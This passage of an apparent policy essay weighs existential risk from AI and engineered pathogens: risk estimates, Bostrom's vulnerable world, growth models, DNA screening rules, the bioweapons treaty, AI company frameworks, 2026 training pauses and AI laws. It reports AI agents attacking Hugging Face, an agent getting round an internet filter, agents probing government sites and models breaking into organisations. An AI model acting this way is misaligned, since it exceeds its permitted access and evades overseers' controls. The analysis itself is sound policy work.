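The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and about half of the 180 or so people present are missing from the matched results. The researchers wrote in any number they liked, whereas the audience picked one of seven ranges, so the 50% is only the midpoint of the range from 40% to 60%. AI also improved a great deal in the more than two years between the surveys. Kestin and Soares mention all of these differences and do not claim to know how much the word "unimpeded" contributed. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people from the same group to one wording or the other.

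The assumption is also ambiguous. It excludes outside intervention, but a company that proceeds unimpeded can still test its models, restrict access to them or decide not to release them. Respondents who trusted companies to be careful could therefore have given a low answer, while others imagined no safeguards at all.

The change in estimates during the event is better evidence about persuasion than about risk. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him for 35 and raised objections to his argument. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the rise to 70% is probably a poor guide to how a well-informed person would answer.

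Carlsmith's calculation gives a rough idea of how much safeguards might reduce the risk once AI systems have begun to do serious damage. He gave a 40% chance that such damage would grow until nearly all of humanity had lost power. If nobody tried to stop it and that loss were certain, his overall risk estimate would rise from about 5% to about 13%. This comparison captures only part of the effect of safeguards, because his other premises already assume that developers test their systems and try to make them safe.

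### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Some theorists have asked more generally whether a civilisation that keeps inventing things can survive without much stronger safeguards. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, but they cannot put a ball back, because nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

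He illustrates this with an alternative history of nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and large factories, a fact about physics that nobody knew in advance. In the alternative history, anyone could have made one by running an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could have banned glass, metal and batteries, but probably not fast enough to prevent some people from destroying cities.

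In Righetti's model, the risk depends heavily on how hard it is to make a dangerous virus. He estimates that in a given year only about one in 100 million ordinary people would try to make one if they could. If all 200 million ordinary people in his model could, there would still be about two attempts a year. If nobody stopped them and a fifth succeeded, an epidemic would begin about every two and a half years.

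Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make governments cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some will always want to cause harm. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people. Such an event would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

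Enabling one murderous person to cause a catastrophe is only one way a technology could be a black ball. It could also give powerful states a strong incentive to strike first, or give millions of people a small incentive to do something harmful, as with carbon emissions. Competition between AI developers resembles these last two cases more than it resembles terrorism, because each company can take more risk than it would if the others stopped, even if none of them wants a catastrophe.

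Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, though he does not claim to have shown that it is true. His image of technologies as balls drawn from an urn is misleading in one respect, because technologies affect one another. A vaccine platform or a good air filter can turn what would have been a black ball into a grey one, so the order in which people invent things matters. This supports developing defences before the technologies they defend against, rather than stopping invention altogether.

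The paper's most controversial claim is that governments might have to watch everyone almost all the time to stop small groups from using a very easy means of destruction, and might need something close to a world government to stop states. Bostrom describes such a surveillance system and acknowledges how easily a tyrant could abuse it. A permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, so the strongest safeguard against one existential risk could increase another. DNA screening and closed AI models carry much less risk of tyranny because they control a few companies rather than the whole population.

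### Whether richer societies buy more safety

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, gives a reason to expect safety to improve over time, which Bostrom's urn does not. They study the hazard rate, which is the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given period if none has happened before. In their model, better technology raises the hazard rate but also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety.

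A simple version has the hazard rate equal to

k × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential output that people keep for consumption, and k is a constant. People give up the rest for safety, so their consumption is A × x. The exponent α measures how much technology increases the danger, and β measures how well sacrifices reduce it.

Suppose that α is 1, β is 2, and people initially give up nothing, so x is 1. If technology improves eightfold and people still give up nothing, the hazard rate also rises eightfold. If they instead consume only a quarter of what they could, the hazard rate changes by a factor of 8 × (1/4)², falling to half its original level. Their consumption still doubles, because a quarter of eight is two.

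People will choose to make such sacrifices only if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as they get richer. Economists measure this with a number usually called γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar, and when γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. In the simple version, if γ is above 1 and β is greater than α, the hazard rate rises with technology at first, then eventually falls once people are rich enough to care about safety. Some economists have found a similar rise and fall in pollution in developing countries.

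Aschenbrenner and Trammell therefore conclude that faster growth usually lowers the total risk. If the hazard rate depends on the level of technology, growing faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. A hazard rate of 0.2% a year gives an 18% chance of catastrophe over a century but only 9.5% over fifty years. Faster growth also lets people afford more safety sooner.

The argument works best for dangers that last as long as a technology exists, such as the risk of nuclear war. It works less well if the danger comes from the act of invention, because then making the same inventions in half the time means facing the same dangers in half the time. The first superintelligent AI might be a danger of that kind. Good policy also takes time. If a company can develop a new generation of AI in months while a treaty takes years, a faster pace could leave people with fewer safeguards at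 each level of technology.

The model's main results assume that society chooses the best level of safety for everyone. Actual companies and countries may not, because each would give up its own output for safety that benefits the whole world. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that bad enough policy can reverse their conclusion. In the example, people become safer by giving up three-quarters of what they could consume, while no country today gives up more than a tiny fraction to reduce the risk from AI or engineered pandemics.

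### How much safety is worth buying

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones looked at what people already pay to avoid death. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, based partly on the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. Spread over twenty years, this comes to $5,000 a year, or around 6% of output per head.

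Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. He estimates that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of its people. Many estimates of the risk from AI are at least 0.3%. His calculation counts only people alive now, so it doesn't depend on any view about the value of future generations.

The amount people would pay to remove a risk is not the same as the amount they should spend, because spending might not work. Jones's model allows for this, and in most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1% of output a year was still worthwhile. The result is a useful guide to how much a society should be willing to pay, but it depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research would reduce the risk, and nobody has good data on that. Spending on masks or DNA screening has a much clearer effect than spending on research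 into making superintelligence obey.

Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much danger people should accept in return for faster growth. It considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of ending humanity. If γ is 1, it is best to run the AI for about forty years, which would raise consumption more than fiftyfold and carry roughly a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2 or more, people should be far more cautious, because they gain much less from becoming richer and still lose everything if they die. γ therefore determines whether people in Jones's model should build the AI at all, just as it leads society to pay for safety in Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model.

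### Why the risk would have to stay low

*High Risk, Low Reward* (Thorstad, 2023) considers existential risk over many centuries. If the risk per century stays at r forever, the expected number of further centuries humanity will survive is (1 − r)/r. That is five centuries at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, and two at his business-as-usual estimate of 1 in 3. The chance of surviving ten centuries would be 16% at the lower risk and less than 2% at the higher one.

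Even a much lower risk would eventually destroy humanity if it stayed constant. At 1% per century, the chance of surviving a thousand centuries would be about 1 in 23,000. For a 50% chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the average risk to about 1 in 1,400 per century, roughly 1/240 of Ord's estimate for this century. Humanity could also survive if the risk fell steadily. If it started at 1 in 6 and halved every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 70%.

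A safeguard is worth much more if it lasts. At a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, halving the risk for one century adds half a century to humanity's expected future, while halving it permanently adds six centuries, twelve times as much. Thorstad shows that if the risk in later centuries stays the same as in this one, removing all of this century's risk adds only one century, however high the risk is. This is because a higher risk makes extinction this century more likely but also shortens the future that would be lost.

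Ord agrees with the arithmetic. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the present period of high risk could last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or fail to survive. He and Thorstad disagree about whether a lasting reduction is likely. Thorstad thinks that people who estimate a high risk now and claim that reducing it would be enormously beneficial need good evidence that the risk will fall and stay low, and that they have not provided it.

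Aschenbrenner and Trammell's curve is one possible reason to expect the risk to fall. Thorstad objected to an early version of their model because it tied the danger to how much people consume, whereas the greatest dangers on Ord's list come from new technology. The 2024 version answers that objection by tying the danger to the level of technology, but it still predicts a fall only if people give up a growing share of output for safety as technology improves.

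AI and biotechnology may differ in how long their safeguards have to last. Some researchers believe that humanity has to create superintelligence safely only once, because a well-behaved system could then help prevent later disasters. If so, one success might lower the risk permanently, although the system would have to keep behaving well. Knowledge of how to make a dangerous pathogen will not disappear, so companies that sell synthetic DNA will have to keep checking orders for as long as anyone might misuse that knowledge.

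## The safeguards in place and how well they hold

A company in the United States can still sell synthetic DNA without checking who ordered it or what the DNA could do. The rules the White House issued in November 2026 bind only people who take federal research money. AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to train or release, although the European Union and some American states have begun to limit that freedom. A forecaster who assumes "present safeguards" therefore assumes a good deal of voluntary restraint.

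### Screening orders for DNA

In 2002 researchers made a poliovirus chemically, which showed that people could misuse gene synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps. By the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software that DNA companies could use voluntarily.

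In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his screen DNA orders. They compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers follow a common protocol, but Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the sale. He and others in the industry are therefore asking for regulation. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials made the same request in June, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

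The White House published its new rules, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes them in detail. Anyone with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also confirm who its customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

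The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, new machines must not run any job that verified software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

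Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford sees real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the rules will make misuse harder but finds some of the key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that they apply only in the United States, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it from anyone. Many older benchtop machines are already in use, and manufacturers do not have to take them back.

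The biggest gap is in screening privately funded orders. NTI notes that suppliers with both publicly and privately funded customers may choose to screen everybody but don't have to, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A Senate bill would close most of this gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that it would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the next session.

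A law that covered every supplier would do much more than one that covered most. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets a target for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and nine in ten of those do it well. Someone who chose a supplier at random would then face effective screening 72% of the time, but someone who knew which suppliers to avoid would never face it. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that make it hard for attackers to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

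American rules might also improve screening abroad. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt the rules to keep selling to American laboratories, which would spread screening without a treaty. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. This risk is worth watching because the industry has asked to be regulated.

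Screening software also goes out of date. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that in 2025 researchers found a weakness in how the software handled sequences redesigned by AI, and that screening companies fixed it before the study appeared. That depended on friendly researchers finding the problem first. Somebody has to pay for such work every year, and Endy doubts that NIST will have the money.

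The government has a poor record on deadlines. The November rules came 15 months late. They replaced a framework whose standard was due to change on 13 October. Eleven days before that date, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that officials had not issued the guidance companies needed. The White House has also lost much of its expertise. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, citing the Washington Post, says that about 30 biosecurity specialists worked there at the end of Joe Biden's presidency. By August 2026 it relied on a handful of people, one of them part-time.

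### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans governments from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, it has no inspectors. Countries spent years negotiating a system of checks, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* that the convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's.

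The Soviet Union and Iraq both broke the treaty, the Soviet Union on a huge scale. But *Biological Weapons Convention*, an encyclopedia article, notes that no country today claims to have biological weapons, to want them or to have a right to use them. CBW Events, a project that follows the treaty's meetings, calls this an underlying success, since the weapons have not spread the way many people feared. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit. But if Olvera is right that disease makes a bad weapon for almost any practical purpose, most governments gave up little by signing. The record is much weaker evidence that a treaty without inspections could keep governments from something they badly wanted, such as more powerful AI.

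Talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are moving slowly. In August 2026, four years into the process, a working group met for the ninth time. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on a body to review new science, but governments still disagreed about how freely countries should share biological materials and equipment. The group has to cover seven areas, including verification, and had five negotiating days left to finish its report for a conference in 2027.

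Inspections would be difficult even if everyone agreed to them. A laboratory that makes vaccines has much of the equipment a weapons programme needs, and companies worry that inspectors will reveal trade secrets. Regular visits could still make a large secret programme harder to run, though they would do little about a small group working in one room.

### Risky research and mirror life

In July 2026 the US government replaced several sets of rules on dangerous pathogen research with one policy. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, officials now look at what an experiment could lead to, whereas the old system relied on a limited list of pathogens. Researchers, institutions and funding agencies must assess the highest-risk work before the government awards any money.

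A list is easy to apply, but scientists in this field can make things that no list includes, so the change makes sense. It also leaves more to judgement, because somebody has to predict how an experiment will turn out, and the people who understand it best are often the ones who want to do it. Like the DNA rules, the policy works through grants, so it gives officials little control over research they don't fund.

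Restraint on mirror life is still largely voluntary. It has held so far, and it meant that some scientists gave up their hopes of making a mirror bacterium. But no company had one to sell, and the first was at least a decade away. Those are about the easiest conditions for stopping a technology, and AI companies face nearly the opposite.

### What AI companies have promised

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the steps they will take if a model acquires them. In its first version, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. It dropped that promise in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company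 now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports instead.

Anthropic's reason is that a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors. A pause by the leading company would matter most, but a significant lead is hard to measure. If several companies are close together, or each thinks the others are close, none has to stop. The requirement to pause is therefore least likely to apply in a tight race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

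OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, "High" and "Critical". The April 2025 version said that if a model reached Critical, the company would halt further development until it had specified safeguards strong enough for that level. OpenAI had to apply that rule within a year and a half.

### The pauses of 2026

On 7 August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in hacking. It paused internal work on the model unless that work met stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced it had also stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level,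 and two days later it began to release the model, reserving the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

OpenAI did stop, which some critics had doubted any company would do. But it went from its first warning to a release in only 27 days, and it alone decided that the new safeguards were good enough. It is also unclear how much the framework contributed to the pause, because the agents had already broken into another company and OpenAI would have been under pressure to act regardless of its rules.

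The second pause was broader. In late September OpenAI said it would suspend training, testing and any use of tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to an agent that got round a filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. The report that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra followed days later.

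This is the best evidence so far that a leading company will accept a real commercial cost. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that same week, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The trigger was also small compared with the July attack, since nobody had broken into anything. But OpenAI set its own condition for restarting and judges whether that condition has been met.

Anthropic took narrower steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, it said it had halted the cybersecurity tests, run by outside partners, in which its models had broken into three organisations. It also said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, though he did not think the whole industry needed to slow down.

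In nearly all these cases a company stopped after its systems misbehaved, and an existing limit on a model's abilities was at most a secondary reason. Stopping in response to misbehavior is useful against faults that first show up in small ways, but it would not help with a system that behaved well until it was too powerful to stop. No company has yet stopped for a year or more while its rivals carried on, which is what some of the people who wrote the frameworks originally had in mind.

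### Laws on advanced AI

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, order a company to withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

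In July the EU postponed the law's rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay matters little for existential risk, because the duties on the largest models remained. How well the law works depends largely on how willing the Commission is to order a powerful American company to withdraw a product, and a few months is too little time to judge that.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is less strict than the European rules. Large developers must publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and they may not punish employees who report dangers. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, that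 is a negligible 0.0025% of revenue, while the maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither New York nor California sets a limit on how much risk a company may take. But California requires companies to follow the plans they publish, so courts can now enforce promises that used to be voluntary. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason to promise less.

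The United States still has no national law of this kind. OpenAI called for one on 9 September. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. No court can enforce the accord, and the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". It could still do some good, since directors would find it harder to say they did not know about a problem an auditor had found.

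The Trump administration has moved some way from its early position of removing obstacles to AI. It began to favour some government control over unreleased systems after new models proved able to hack computer networks, UNN reports. Trump has also said that he will never "stifle" the technology, so it is hard to guess how far this shift will go.

### Talks between governments

After a summit in September, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on superintelligence. China calls the dialogue one on AI. The two governments have not agreed to any limits, but the channel could matter in a crisis. If agents from one country attacked computers in the other, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim might take it for a deliberate act by a hostile state.

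Wider negotiations have gone badly. In November a UN conference on weapons that choose their own targets ended with an agreement to talk for two more years. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots but no firm commitment to rein them in* reports that most countries wanted to work towards a treaty, but the conference decides by consensus, so a single government can block one. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who also chairs the talks on biological weapons, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

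Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, considers an international agreement against using AI to make biological weapons unrealistic. The history of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention gives this view some support, at least on verification. But governments signed that convention during the Cold War, so rivalry alone does not make an agreement impossible.

### Which technology is easier to control

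| | Advanced AI | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| People able to cause a catastrophe | A few companies, for now | Dozens to thousands of trained people, depending on the estimate |
| Inputs that outsiders can see | Chips, electricity and data centres | DNA orders, but little else |
| Commercial pressure | Very strong | Weak for the most dangerous work |
| Ease of copying | Very easy for anyone who has the model's files | Easy for knowledge, hard for laboratory skill |

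On the first two points, AI looks much more manageable than biotechnology. Training a leading model takes a vast number of advanced chips, which are harder to hide than a few flasks. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a handful of governments could control the supply. Biology has no exact equivalent, but DNA suppliers come closest, which is why so much of biosecurity policy concentrates on them.

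Controls on chips can delay the spread of a given AI ability, but they cannot prevent it for long unless governments also restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues found that the efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 40 in five. Restricting research would be far more intrusive than controlling chips, and compliance would be much harder to check.

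If a company publishes a model's files, or a thief steals them, other people can run the model and remove its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. A published genome can't be recalled either, but turning it into a working virus still takes materials and practical skill. Most of the novices in Active Site's trial failed at this even with help.

Commercial pressure works strongly against control of AI. Hardly anyone would make money from a more dangerous pathogen, and DNA companies lose only a few sales by screening. AI companies, by contrast, sell the very thing that may be dangerous. A more capable model earns more, and investors have put in hundreds of billions of dollars expecting the next one to be more capable still.

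Governments could stop a leading AI project more easily than a secret biological one, but they are much less willing to. The biological safeguards most likely to last are those that place little burden on anyone, such as DNA screening. For AI, the comparable measures are reporting and outside testing. These would show governments when to act, but governments would still have to be willing to act.

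### The dispute over slowing AI

Scher and colleagues want governments to agree to limit the size of training runs and to move large clusters of AI chips to places that inspectors can monitor. They think a halt should last until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes milder measures: outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

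The case for slowing down is that safety research and legislation need time, and that a rule binding every developer would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone. The 2026 pauses slightly strengthen this case by showing that stopping is technically simple and that a company can survive it.

Opponents answer that delay would also cause deaths. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, mostly through better medicine, delaying it by a year would result in six million more deaths, or 0.07% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the figure would be nearly 0.4 points.

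Those reductions are small for anyone who accepts Ord's estimate of 10%, or even a tenth of it. For a superforecaster who puts the risk by 2100 at 0.38%, a year's delay would have to remove between a fifth and nearly all of that risk. Even if the two sides agreed on the risk, they could disagree about whether a delay would reduce it. A year spent on good safety research might reduce it, but a year in which companies stockpiled chips and then raced to catch up could increase it.

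Critics also object that restrictions concentrate power. If only a few licensed companies may build the best systems, those companies and the governments that license them gain control over everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor add that relying on a few approved models creates single points of failure, and they would rather strengthen society's defences so that no one model can do much harm. The worry about concentrated power is serious because a permanent dictatorship is one of the catastrophes that slowing down is meant to prevent. But an unrestricted race may also concentrate power, since few companies can afford to take part.

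The objection is strongest against rules that ban open models while leaving the largest companies free to continue, and much weaker against limits that apply to those companies first, such as a cap on training runs. A cap would require a body that could inspect data centres around the world and that people trusted not to abuse its access.

In Washington, opponents of limits on AI mostly argue that China could take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. That objection doesn't apply to a limit that both countries could verify, but neither government has offered one. Monitoring chips well enough to detect cheating would also take preparation, which has to begin before the monitoring is needed.
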